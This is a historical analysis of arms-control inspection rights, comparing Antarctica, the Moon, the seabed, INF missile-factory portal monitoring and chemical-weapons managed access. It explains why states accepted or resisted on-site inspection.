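The Soviet Union accepted inspection more readily than Eisenhower had feared. In April 1959 Daniels and a Soviet diplomat agreed that both sides could probably accept dropping a limit on the number of observers. On May 11 the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch and told him he foresaw no major difficulties over inspection (Daniels, 1959, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959*). After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the two governments disagreed only about which other countries could join the treaty and how to settle disputes. They had in effect settled the most intrusive inspection clause of the Cold War five months before the conference, and it does not seem to have been one of the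 harder points.

The treaty met more resistance in the US Senate. In June 1960, after a summit between Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev collapsed, witnesses before the Foreign Relations Committee revived the old arguments against the treaty. A New Zealand newspaper complained about this testimony in an editorial, *Antarctic Treaty* (Papers Past, 1960). The Senate approved the treaty that August.

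### Why both sides could live with it

Americans also expressed their fear of Soviet bases in public. The historian Peter Beck cites a magazine article of June 1959 about the "Red threat from Antarctica", and a warning in The New York Times as the conference opened that the Russians must never turn the region into "a kind of Antarctic Albania". (Albania was then a Soviet ally on the Mediterranean.) Without such fears, the United States would have had little reason to insist on inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, these fears raised the amount of inspection the Americans needed.

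The best-documented explanation is that Antarctica had little military value. The CIA had no evidence of a current Soviet military interest there beyond the possible usefulness of scientific data. It considered missile tests and bases for submarines or aircraft possible but unlikely. Burke, who opposed the plan, doubted that Antarctic bases were feasible at all. These judgments were made privately by people on both sides of the argument in Washington.

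But low value explains the ban on bases better than it explains the inspections. A state loses little by promising not to build a base it does not want, and if no state was ever going to want one, a promise might have been enough without inspections. Dulles's long view explains why the Americans wanted inspections as well. The continent was worth little in 1958 but might be worth more in 1980, so it made sense to secure a strong right of inspection while states still had little to lose by granting it. Low value also made inspection easier to accept indirectly, because armed forces did little in Antarctica and so had little there to hide.

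The evidence that states had few secrets in Antarctica is mostly indirect. At the three meetings of early 1958, no American official gave a shortage of secrets as a reason to accept inspection, but none objected that Soviet inspectors would learn too much at American stations. The Joint Chiefs were looking for arguments against the plan, and this would have been a natural one to use if they had believed it. Their silence is limited evidence, because the officials were then discussing joint administration and territorial claims, and the United States did not present its draft articles to the other governments until November.

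In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet government would allow only a few inspections a year on its own territory, although it had already accepted unlimited inspection in Antarctica. Its political system and its suspicion of American spying had changed little in four years, and the main difference was the place. Inspectors travelling across the Soviet Union would pass military bases, closed cities and much else that Moscow wanted to hide, but they would pass nothing comparable on the way to an Antarctic research station.

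Sovereignty was also less of a problem in Antarctica. Seven states claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula. *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*, a talk Warren Reynolds gave to the first American observers (1963), describes how an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British explorers in the 1952–53 season. The British later tore down an Argentine hut and a Chilean one. Under ordinary rules, each of these governments would have had to worry that an inspection might weaken its claim. Britain might have seemed to recognize Argentina's title to the ground if it asked permission to visit an Argentine station, and Argentina might have seemed to give up that title if it let British inspectors enter without needing permission.

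Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty let states accept inspection without putting their territorial claims at risk. It provides that nothing in the treaty gives up a claim, that nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken one, and that nobody may make a new claim. Under Article VIII, observers are subject only to their own country's law while they carry out their duties, so a claimant state cannot arrest them to demonstrate its authority.

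Contemporary documents support this explanation well. Washington's invitation to the other governments in May 1958, which Reynolds read out in full, proposed freezing the legal position for as long as the treaty lasted. Time's *Disarming the Penguins*, a report on the signing, attributed the agreement on a "no-strings-attached" inspection system partly to neither superpower claiming any territory in Antarctica. The arrangement was an improvement for the Soviet Union, because all its stations were in the sector that Australia claimed, and a treaty that opened the continent to everyone made it harder for Australia to object to them.

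The claimants would probably not have accepted inspection without Article IV, which promised that visits would not affect land claims. But that promise may not have been enough by itself to make unlimited inspection acceptable. It would have done little to reassure military leaders if the stations had been full of advanced weapons.

Concerns about secrets and sovereignty are hard to separate because Antarctica made both easier to deal with. Ships allow a partial separation, because naval vessels are normally immune from foreign inspection everywhere, and Article IV, which concerns territory, did not soften the loss of that immunity. When the US Navy considered in 1961 what would happen if foreign observers came aboard, it asked the State Department about classified papers. This single exchange of messages is slight evidence, but it suggests that the Navy could accept the visit itself and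 was worried about what the visitors might read.

Inspection seemed less strange because scientists from different countries already worked together and stayed at each other's bases. During the International Geophysical Year, meteorologists from several countries worked at McMurdo, where they collected weather reports from all the stations and told pilots where it was safe to fly. Reynolds mentions a Soviet scientist who fell ill while at the American Byrd Station, and the Americans flew the scientist to a hospital in New Zealand. Someone who lives at a station learns more about it than an inspector who visits for an afternoon, so a country that already had Soviet guests risked little more by admitting Soviet inspectors.

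The 1958 invitation presented the treaty as a way to continue this cooperation, and according to Daniels most American scientists favored an international regime. But the Geophysical Year covered the whole world, and governments that shared weather data from their home territory did not open that territory to arms inspectors, so scientific cooperation cannot have been enough to make them accept inspection in Antarctica. Officials also saw Antarctic science as partly a cover for other activities. Beck quotes a passage that he thinks reveals official American thinking, which describes science as "the shield behind which these activities are carried out".

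Some people also hoped that Antarctica would set a precedent for disarmament elsewhere. The New Zealand editorial of 1960 called the treaty "the world's first international system of arms inspection" and recalled that many had applauded it as a possible forerunner of a worldwide one. The historian Ryan Musto, writing in *Polar Record* in 2019, examined the treaty's role as a precedent for later arms control. The hope was real, but its influence on the two superpowers' decisions is mostly a later inference. The closest evidence on Soviet motives comes from the CIA, which predicted that Moscow would decide with other East–West negotiations in mind and might not want to look unreasonable. The Joint Chiefs saw the chance that the Soviets would propose a similar scheme elsewhere as a reason to reject the plan.

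### Classified papers on American ships

Antarctica had some secrets. The ships in the Navy's annual supply operation, Deep Freeze, also had other duties and carried codes and classified documents. An observer could ask to board them while they were unloading. In the autumn of 1961, a few months after the treaty came into force, the Navy asked the State Department what to do.

Owen, the State Department's special assistant for Antarctica, wrote in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs* that the Navy had already dealt with the most sensitive material. By his account, ships that might face inspection carried only code equipment that an observer could see without learning anything damaging, or equipment for which the Navy could eliminate the risk. Other classified papers were harder to deal with because some had to stay on board.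 The USS Arneb reported that it had been ordered to reduce its code materials, but that it carried other documents of every classification and would keep doing so unless told otherwise.

The Navy wanted to interpret the treaty as allowing an observer to confirm only that papers were papers. Owen drafted a policy along these lines, under which the United States would maintain that Article VII gave nobody the right to read books, documents or other written material. Its personnel would let observers examine anything marked "Secret" or "Confidential" only enough to see that it was a document. Ships and stations would also keep classified documents to "the essential minimum".

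This was an early form of managed access. The observer could enter the room and see the shelf, but the host could protect what was written on the pages. Owen called the question one of the first instances of "inspection law". His draft did not oblige the host to offer alternative evidence, which managed access also requires, but this hardly mattered in Antarctica. The treaty prohibits bases, weapons tests and explosions, so an observer who knows that a locked cabinet contains only paper, such as a binder of naval signals, knows nearly everything about it relevant to compliance.

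The draft was a proposal, which Owen sent to the deputy director of the government's new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asking for the agency's agreement or other views. It shows how American officials were thinking in 1961, but not that the government adopted the policy or that any other party to the treaty accepted the American reading.

Even so, the exchange suggests that Antarctica was partly kept empty of secrets on purpose. The Navy could choose what to send south, so it left its more sensitive codes behind, and Owen wanted it to leave most of its papers behind too. A government can do this when its secrets are portable and the work at the site does not depend on them. American crews needed some classified documents to run a ship, but they could unload food and fuel at McMurdo without the more sensitive codes.

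The Americans also had to keep some advanced technology at McMurdo, where the Navy ran a nuclear reactor. Reynolds told the observers that they might hear a loudspeaker announce that the station was switching to nuclear power. The treaty allows nuclear power, and foreign observers had the right to see the plant. They could learn that it existed and roughly how it worked, but this apparently did the United States little harm.

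### The inspections

The treaty came into force in June 1961, but the United States did not appoint observers until late 1963. It was the first party to do so, according to a New Zealand newspaper report from that November in Papers Past. In the meantime, officials had discussed whether to inspect at all and whether scientific missions could double as inspections, judging by the headings in the State Department's *Index* to its published documents. The delay does not suggest that anyone in Washington expected the Soviets to build a missile base soon.

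New Zealand was one of the first countries to inspect, in 1963, according to *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica*, a 1966 newspaper report in Papers Past. The Americans followed in January 1964 with two teams. One visited Argentine, Chilean and British stations and the other visited French, New Zealand and Soviet ones, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the inspections. The second team reached New Zealand's Scott Base and the Soviet stations Vostok, deep in the interior, and Mirny, on the coast, according to Papers Past's *Antarctic Inspectors*. The observers reported in May that they had found no violation of the treaty.

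Judging by the observers it chose, Washington seems to have expected to learn about both Soviet conduct and Soviet science. The team that went to the Soviet stations included John Guthrie, who ran the State Department's office for Soviet affairs, and Victor Scheffer, a specialist in marine mammals, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1963). Guthrie could presumably judge how the Soviets behaved, and Scheffer could talk to scientists about their work and tell whether someone presented as a biologist really was one. The choice of countries was also sensible, because five of the six were friendly to the United States, and a Soviet official could hardly take offense at a procedure that the Americans had just applied to the British. Reynolds also warned the observers not to mention the demolished huts on the peninsula, "even in a jocular fashion".

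The United States named new observers in 1966 and inspected again in later years. R. Tucker Scully, the State Department official responsible for polar affairs, described the January 1980 visits in *Inspection of non-U.S. stations in Antarctica* and called inspection one of the important but least known activities of the American program. By early 2024 no observers from any country had publicly reported a weapons test or a military base.

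This record is weak evidence that inspection deters cheating, because few governments seem to have been tempted to cheat. It is better evidence that inspection placed little burden on hosts, which admitted observers from hostile states during the worst years of the Cold War and again in January 2026. The burden was light partly because inspectors seldom came. With about one inspection a year for dozens of stations, most stations could go many years without a visit. The difficulty of reaching the stations, which may require an icebreaker, also made it much easier for states to grant a right of entry at any time.

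### Satellite equipment

Space technology is the strongest reason to think that Antarctica is less empty today. A satellite in a low polar orbit passes near the South Pole about fourteen times a day but comes within range of a given place near the equator only a few times, so an antenna in Antarctica can exchange data with it unusually often. India's Bharati station, in the Larsemann Hills, collects images from the country's earth-observation satellites. Images of this kind can help farmers and weather forecasters, and many of them can also help armies.

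In February 1958, before the treaty existed, the CIA noted that Antarctica might be valuable for monitoring satellites used for reconnaissance and other military missions, though it doubted that the Soviets would build bases there. The first satellite had reached orbit four months earlier.

Recent worries are mostly about China. Researchers at CSIS warned in 2023 that a satellite ground station planned for Qinling, China's newest Antarctic base, could also collect signals intelligence on Australia and New Zealand. Muntean's team visited the base in 2020, before it was finished, and he wants inspectors to examine this kind of equipment more closely.

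It is not obvious what observers should look for. They can photograph a dish, measure it, note where it points and ask what it is for, but it will look much the same whether it is downloading pictures of sea ice or listening to someone else's satellite. Its use depends on the frequencies it receives and what the operators do with the data, both of which are mostly a matter of software and files. If a host applied Owen's reasoning from 1961 to a computer, an observer could confirm that it was a server but could not examine its files. That restriction barely limited inspections for forts and missiles, but it limits them more when the evidence is in the files.

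The law is also unclear. The treaty bans "measures of a military nature" but allows military equipment for peaceful purposes, and it does not mention data that serve both military and peaceful purposes. A navigation reference station helps both guided missiles and survey ships, and its owner can truthfully describe it as scientific. Even an observer who read every file might not know whether the station had broken the treaty.

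Vaynman and Volpe place space technology since 1970 in their dead zone, so each new ground station brings a small version of that problem to Antarctica. A research station with a few antennas is still much less sensitive than a missile factory, and a government can often put a highly sensitive listening post somewhere that foreign inspectors have no right to enter.

Governments have not responded by narrowing access, as the American visits of January 2026 showed, but observers can now learn less from a visit. For observers to learn as much as before, the parties might have to let them examine receiver settings, logs or samples of data, and some hosts would then have something to lose.

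## Why was access narrower on the Moon and the seabed?

Inspectors have weaker rights on the Moon and the seabed than in Antarctica, even though both places were almost empty of people. The American Defense Department accepted arms control in Antarctica only on the condition that it set no precedent for outer space. President Eisenhower nevertheless proposed to the United Nations in September 1960 that states apply the Antarctic Treaty's principles there, and two later treaties borrowed from it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans such weapons from the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast.

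| | Antarctica (Article VII) | The Moon (Article XII) | The seabed (Article III) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who may check** | Founding states and later parties with substantial research there | Any party, on a basis of reciprocity | Any party, alone or with help |
| **What they may do** | Enter all stations and see all equipment | Visit all stations, equipment and vehicles | Observe from outside without interfering |
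| **When** | At any time | After reasonable advance notice | At any time for observation, but only by agreement for anything closer |
| **What is left out** | Ships and aircraft, except where they load or unload | Everything in orbit | The zone within twelve miles of the coast |

*Artículo XII*, by the legal scholar Lesley Jane Smith, goes through the Moon clause phrase by phrase. The clause is narrower than the Antarctic one mainly because visitors must give notice and consult the host about safety. Inspectors in Antarctica usually give some notice anyway, so the practical difference may be small. The Moon clause is wider in one respect, because a state can use it without doing research there.

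The seabed clause is much weaker. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Seabed Treaty Text*, a state that still has reasonable doubts after observing an activity must consult the state responsible for it. If the doubts persist, the parties cooperate on further procedures "as may be agreed", which can include inspection, so a host can keep inspectors out by not agreeing.

### Bargaining over the Moon

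In June 1966 the United States proposed a right to visit installations on celestial bodies "at all times". The Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, accepted visits in principle but wanted the two sides to agree on each date beforehand. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, objected that this would give the host a kind of veto, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966).

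They also disagreed about reciprocity. Goldberg was willing to include the word if it meant only that a state that had refused visitors could be refused in turn. Under that reading, others could visit a state even if it had never visited anyone or asked to.

Bulgaria defended the Soviet position by pointing to the conditions in which people on the Moon would have to live and work. Other delegations took safety seriously but did not think it required the host's consent. Britain warned that requiring a specific agreement for every visit might frustrate the principle of open access. Mexico pointed out that nobody knew whether such an agreement would take hours or months, and suggested that visitors simply announce the date and which installation they would visit. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966) contains both statements.

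In September the Americans dropped "at all times" and added advance notice, consultation, safety precautions and reciprocity, as Goldberg explained in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966). Their new wording became the basis of Article XII. *Russian Demand On Space Shots*, a report in the newspaper The Press (1966), said the Americans had abandoned their insistence on open access. This seems too strong, because the Soviet Union did not get its requirement for agreed dates either. A 1967 comment, reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal (2017), counted the right to visit among the treaty's three outstanding provisions and said it went beyond the State Department's initial plans.

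The concession probably did not weaken inspection much. A trip to the Moon takes days and begins with a large rocket launch, so a surprise visit was never very realistic.

Secrets on the Moon do not easily explain the Soviet position, since the Moon held only a few robotic probes in 1966. Later spacecraft could have brought secrets with them. Goldberg acknowledged that much space equipment came from military research, and the American lunar program had some secrets. A declassified paper from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, discusses how to handle information about a test of a camera for the lunar mapping program (NRO's *Alternative Operational/Information Plans for an Earth-Orbiting Test of the UPWARD Camera*). But such a camera would presumably have photographed the Moon from orbit, where Article XII gives nobody a right to see it.

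Soviet delegates did not mention secrecy, but they probably would not have done so even if it had been their reason. Safety is better documented as a reason, but it does not fully explain their behavior. When the Americans offered notice and precautions, Goldberg found the Soviet delegation reluctant even to discuss the new text. Morozov instead pressed for a rule requiring any country that let one state track spacecraft from its territory to offer the same tracking facilities to every other party. The Soviet Union may have been holding back on access partly to get this rule.

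### Satellites in orbit

Orbit did contain secrets. A US policy paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian lists communications, observation and navigation among the military uses of space. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but gives nobody the right to inspect a satellite.

This fits the idea that states refuse inspection where they have secrets, but there are at least two other explanations. Boarding another country's satellite would have been extremely difficult in 1967. The United States also thought it could manage without inspectors. According to the official American account on the Federation of American Scientists website, the United States supported a 1963 United Nations resolution against such weapons because it judged its tracking systems good enough to detect launches and objects in orbit. Tracking a satellite does not show what is inside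 it, so American confidence in doing without inspectors probably also depended on the belief that nobody had much reason to cheat.

The negotiators never had to test whether secrecy alone would have kept inspectors out. The American draft of 1966 covered only celestial bodies, and the Soviet text on visits had the same limit. Italy proposed "free, immediate access" to the stations and vessels of all states active in outer space, which could be read as including orbit, but soon withdrew this proposal in favor of the American one.

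### Why the United States resisted inspection at sea

The United States took almost the opposite position on the seabed from the one it took on Antarctica. In May 1968 Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked senior officials whether the deep ocean should be free of nuclear weapons, as Antarctica and outer space were. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Nitze replied that the sea was a better place for American nuclear weapons than for Soviet ones, because the United States had better access to it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs listed several possible systems, including missiles in tunnels and a vehicle that would crawl along the bottom. None was in the Pentagon's five-year program, according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*.

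The United States was already using the seabed to listen for submarines with SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones. Rusk asked whether the Soviets knew about the network, and an admiral told him that they did. But the Soviets could know that it existed without knowing where each part was or how well it worked.

The Pentagon raised the danger of spying the following month. *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)* (Nitze, 1968) enclosed a memorandum for President Johnson on the disputes within the government. The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs would not rule out that a seabed treaty could become a device for "legal" military and industrial espionage.

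In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military activity on the seabed and opening every installation there to inspection, provided that access was reciprocal. The United States wanted to ban only weapons of mass destruction. Its negotiating instructions, in *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (Office of the Historian, 1969), said that the American ban would not affect "such vital on-going activities as surveillance or deployment of missile submarines".

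The clearest evidence about secrecy dates from that April, when the Joint Chiefs recommended having no inspection article at all. Ware (1969), in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, forwarded their views to the Secretary of Defense and admitted that this reversed a long-held position that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection. He attributed the reversal to the difficulty of inspecting anything in such a hostile environment. The Chiefs' own paper gave additional reasons:

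- The hard part of checking the ban would be finding a suspicious device, and a right to inspect devices would not help with that.
- International law already allowed states to photograph and X-ray a device and measure its emissions, so an inspection article would add only the right to take it apart.
- The United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than anyone else, while the Soviets were thought to have "little or nothing" there to inspect.
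- An inspection article could lead to pressure on the United States to reveal where all its underwater installations were and what they did.

The Chiefs concluded that inspection would do the United States more harm than good. This is an example of the trade-off between transparency and security, since inspection would have improved detection only slightly while exposing a great deal. The exposure would also have been unequal, because the treaty would have given both superpowers the same right to inspect, but only the United States had much to reveal.

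They also noticed a risk to the inspecting side, because asking to examine a particular object on the ocean floor would reveal to its owner that someone had found it, and perhaps how. If the treaty had no inspection article, the United States could respond to a violation by withdrawing, without exposing its intelligence source.

The Chiefs opposed the whole seabed treaty, so they had a motive to collect objections. But they had also opposed the Antarctic plan, and had not complained about exposure then. Since they did complain about it on the seabed, their earlier silence suggests that exposure worried them less in Antarctica. Officials with less at stake also treated exposure as a concern. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that none of the disputed points was of overriding importance. On inspection, it weighed the military's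 wish to keep the Soviets away from American installations against the awkwardness of "asking for less inspection than the Russians are prepared to accept".

The Soviet offer was probably less generous than it looked. Keeny and Halperin expected Moscow to accept a treaty without inspection, and a state with few seabed installations gives up little by offering to open them all.

### How the two sides settled the seabed clause

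On May 22, 1969, the American negotiator Adrian Fisher presented a draft that relied on observation and consultation. He argued that an illegal missile installation would have visible features, such as hatches large enough for a launch, communications equipment or an airlock for its crew. He also expected a violator to build many such installations. His statement is in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969).

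His public confidence went somewhat further than the internal assessments. The year before, Defense Secretary Clifford had reported to Johnson that the government could almost certainly detect large construction work on the seabed but would find it difficult to determine exactly what was being built. Some small deployments would probably escape notice. The United States was therefore willing to accept a gap in detection, presumably because a few hidden weapons on the ocean floor would have added little to the thousands each side had elsewhere.

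In August the Soviet Union gave up its demand for full demilitarization. It still wanted a right to "verify" rather than merely "observe", but it conceded that this would not include access to installations (Gerard Smith, *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, 1969). Washington would accept "verify" only if the negotiating record showed that the word implied no right of entry and no duty to disclose permitted activities (Office of the Historian, *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State*, 1969).

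The second part of the condition helps distinguish secrecy from a wish to keep using the seabed for military purposes. The Soviet draft of March would have banned many American activities, so the United States had reason to oppose it whether or not those activities were secret. By September the ban covered only weapons of mass destruction, so American surveillance equipment would have been legal, but the United States still did not want to disclose it.

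Smaller states worried that they could not check compliance themselves, because observing the deep ocean requires ships and equipment that most of them lacked. According to the American account published by FAS, the treaty lets them ask another party for help or use procedures within the United Nations. These options do not give them much independence from the superpowers they might want to check.

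### Danger, cost and sovereignty

Fisher gave other reasons for not copying the Moon clause. States had renounced territorial claims on the Moon, but they claimed jurisdiction over parts of the seabed and had a growing number of scientific and commercial uses for it. Entering an installation at great depth would also be dangerous and extremely expensive, and might require equipment designed for that installation.

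Inspection visits could endanger the host's crew as well as the inspectors. That is a good reason to require notice and precautions, as on the Moon, or to let a host refuse entry when a visit would be unsafe. Expense is a weaker reason to refuse a right of inspection. If the inspecting state pays, a right that is very expensive to use will mostly go unused and do the host little harm. Antarctic inspections were also expensive, and the United States insisted on them anyway.

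Jurisdiction mattered more at sea than on the Moon, but the negotiators could write a clause protecting existing claims, and the American draft borrowed this idea from the Antarctic Treaty. None of these reasons explains the concern about revealing permitted installations, so secrecy probably had a separate effect. The documents do not show whether the United States would have accepted a right of entry if the installations had contained no secrets, because the practical problems would have remained.

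The common explanation for Antarctic inspection therefore needs two changes. A lack of secrets makes strong access easier to accept but does not guarantee it, since the Moon was emptier than Antarctica and still got a weaker access clause. A place with almost no people can also hold secrets. Access to the seabed was narrower because of the equipment the United States had already put there and the weapons it might want to add.

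The same distinction applies to the Arctic. Even if nobody wanted to hold the ice itself, the shortest bomber and missile routes between the superpowers crossed it, and submarines could hide beneath it. Inspectors with the same rights as in Antarctica would have had access to early-warning radars as well as weather stations. This weakens a 1964 argument that the Arctic could follow Antarctica's example because it also had little military value.

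## How did inspectors enter missile, chemical and nuclear plants that held secrets?

In 1969 the United States did not want to tell the Soviet Union where its seabed equipment was. Twenty years later, it let Soviet inspectors check shipments leaving a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, according to an official inspection history that FAS has published. American inspectors were doing the same job outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. The Soviet inspectors lived near Magna, in a West Jordan apartment complex that the American government had built for them at Soviet expense.

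Both plants still held secrets, and so did the chemical works and uranium plants that other agreements opened to inspectors. Negotiators usually found a way to let inspectors check one fact about a site while hiding most of the rest. They accepted less certainty as a result, and they failed to find such an arrangement for biological weapons.

### The retreat from "anywhere, anytime"

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The figures in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) add up to 2,692 missiles destroyed under the treaty. Neither side could check the ban from outside. Satellites could count missile silos, but these missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night.

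In March 1987 the United States proposed short-notice inspections of any site where the other side might be hiding missiles. Coe and Vaynman place the American call for "anytime anywhere" inspections earlier, in the first round of talks, which ended in 1983. March 1987 is probably the right date for the formal proposal. *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a history by the American arms control agency, dates it to March 12, 1987, and the newspaper article that Coe and Vaynman cite appeared that same week.

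The United States was used to Soviet refusals, but this time, according to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting. The acceptance was at most partial, because the draft treaty Moscow presented in April left out suspect sites. But that draft would have opened private factories and American bases in other countries, and Soviet officials publicly claimed that their plan was stricter. Some of these offers were probably bluffs.

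American officials now had to consider that Soviet inspectors could use the same rights in the United States. Coe and Vaynman recount in their appendix that officials worried about exposing stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. They nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA favored dropping on-site inspection altogether. According to the arms control agency's history, the government also weighed the effect on private property and concluded that inspections "short of 'anywhere, anytime'" served American interests better.

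Paul Nitze, who in 1968 had defended the option of putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, was President Reagan's arms control adviser by 1987. In a speech that December, preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), he admitted that the INF treaty could not guarantee that no missile remained hidden. He said that only inspection at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of such a guarantee, and he did not think it was in American interests to give Soviet inspectors the same right. He argued that the gap was tolerable because the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train crews to fire them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, and the missiles would have little military value without these things.

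Some people in Washington were more worried. A newspaper report in the same CIA file describes a dispute in early 1988 over whether the Soviet Union had more SS-20s, its main missile of this kind, than the 650 it had declared. Inspectors could count the declared missiles, but counting them would not show whether others existed.

A change in the limit made the retreat easier. Until July 1987, each side was to keep 100 warheads on its longer-range missiles of this kind, so an inspector who found such a missile would have had to work out whether it was allowed. Under a complete ban, any such missile would be evidence of cheating once the deadline for destroying them had passed. A few hidden weapons matter more under a ban, but a ban can also make them easier to recognize. Coe and Vaynman's observation that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero therefore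 does not hold for every weapon.

### Watching one gate

The factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. In October 1987 Soviet negotiators said that the two missiles' first stages looked alike from outside. If American inspectors examined every missile by hand to tell the two apart, they would learn a great deal about the SS-25. The Soviet side instead revived an American idea and offered to let inspectors watch the factory's exit permanently. In return it got the same right at Magna, where the Hercules company had made stages for the banned American Pershing II.

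The inspectors stayed outside the fence. The treaty's inspection protocol, which FAS has published, sets out what they could do there:

- The site could have one main exit for missiles and at most two others, which the inspectors could monitor with sensors.
- Before any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile reached the main exit, the plant had to declare whether it contained a missile.
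- The inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light.
- If a large vehicle supposedly carried no missile, the host had to show that any big container or covered object inside was something else.
- If it did carry a missile, the inspectors could measure the container and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also look inside, but the missile had to stay in its container.

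At Votkinsk, inspectors used CargoScan, an X-ray machine that scanned railcars as a cable pulled them past. The second stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 had different dimensions, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring only the length and diameter of that stage. They did not need to see the SS-25's guidance system or the inside of the factory.

The Soviet Union still worried about what CargoScan would record. In early March 1990 a missile left the plant before the two sides had agreed that the machine was ready, and the Americans kept its railcar under observation in a building at the gate for several days. On March 9, according to FAS, the Soviets removed the railcar and sent out two more missiles without letting the Americans scan them. The Americans photographed the first railcar and had its canister opened, which the treaty allowed, and Secretary of State James Baker protested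 to Moscow. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns, and the machine was working by the end of the month. Inspectors had worked at the gate without it since July 1988, using manual measurements and their right to open a few canisters.

The technology was available partly because the Pentagon had asked for it early. Sandia National Laboratory began work on monitoring factory exits in late 1983, after the first round of talks had broken down, and later built a full-scale demonstration site. *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (Toivanen, 2017) finds that the methods existed before the negotiators raised the subject and became useful once politics had changed. This suggests that the technology was necessary for the bargain but not sufficient.

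For short-notice inspections of missile bases, inspectors named the base only after landing, and the host then had nine hours to get them there. They could enter any building or container big enough to hold a banned missile or other banned equipment, but could examine anything smaller only from outside. Only the host could take photographs, at the inspectors' request.

Inspectors needed an extra check at SS-25 bases because a sealed SS-25 canister might hold an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their canisters gave off different neutron patterns. American inspectors measured both types in 1989 to set a benchmark. According to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, if a later reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened whatever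 the readings showed, so a host that had faked the neutron pattern would still risk exposure at every visit.

These methods worked because a missile is large and has known dimensions. Inspectors at the factory gate could catch an SS-20 on its way out without knowing what else went on inside. The inspections ended in 2001, well before the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty over it in 2019, so that dispute is little evidence of how well the inspections had worked.

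### Managed access at chemical plants

A pesticide plant can use much of the equipment needed to make nerve agents, and a truck leaving it may carry either product in similar drums, so inspectors have to go inside as well as watch the gate. During the Cold War, American officials disagreed about how much access inspectors should have. In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported "unimpeded" inspection of all government-owned facilities under a future chemical treaty. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department objected that Soviet inspectors could enter sensitive American sites simply by lodging a complaint, and they did not want the United States to propose terms it could not accept.

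The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for managed access. A state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, although the convention's Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive one by a three-quarters vote. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the procedure from the convention's verification annex. For a site the host has never declared, the latest permitted times are as follows.

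| Hours after the team lands | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 12 before landing | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the accuser's boundary for the site or proposes a wider one |
| 36 | The team reaches the boundary and starts watching the exits |
| 108 | The team gets access inside |

Declared chemical plants have less time before inspectors enter. The team must reach the plant's boundary within 24 hours of landing, and the pre-inspection briefing can last no more than three hours.

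The long wait to enter an undeclared site gives a cheater less chance to remove evidence than it seems to. Inspectors can film the traffic and sample air, soil and waste water from a strip up to 50 meters wide around the boundary. They can also inspect departing vehicles, although the host may limit what they see. They have no right to search people or private cars. A cheater could hardly remove a reactor vessel under these rules, but someone could carry out a notebook or a small bottle.

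Once inside, the team has to negotiate access to each place. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, and ask the inspectors to pick only some of the buildings, or only some of the rooms in a sensitive building. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may choose five. If one building holds evidence of a weapons program, they have a 25 percent chance of choosing it. If three do, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 60 percent. The host exposes only a quarter of the buildings, but it cannot prepare just those five because it doesn't know which ones the inspectors will choose.

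A host that covers something must offer inspectors other evidence about it. This rule closely follows the missile treaty, which gives the same examples of lifting part of a shroud and letting inspectors look in from the entrance. The rule is harder to apply to chemicals, because inspectors who can see from the doorway that a room contains no missile still cannot tell what is in a tank.

Chemical inspectors have an advantage because production leaves traces that a sample can pick up even after someone has removed the product. But the host has the right to protect its legitimate chemistry by limiting the analysis to listed chemicals, so the test will miss a new agent that is not on the list.

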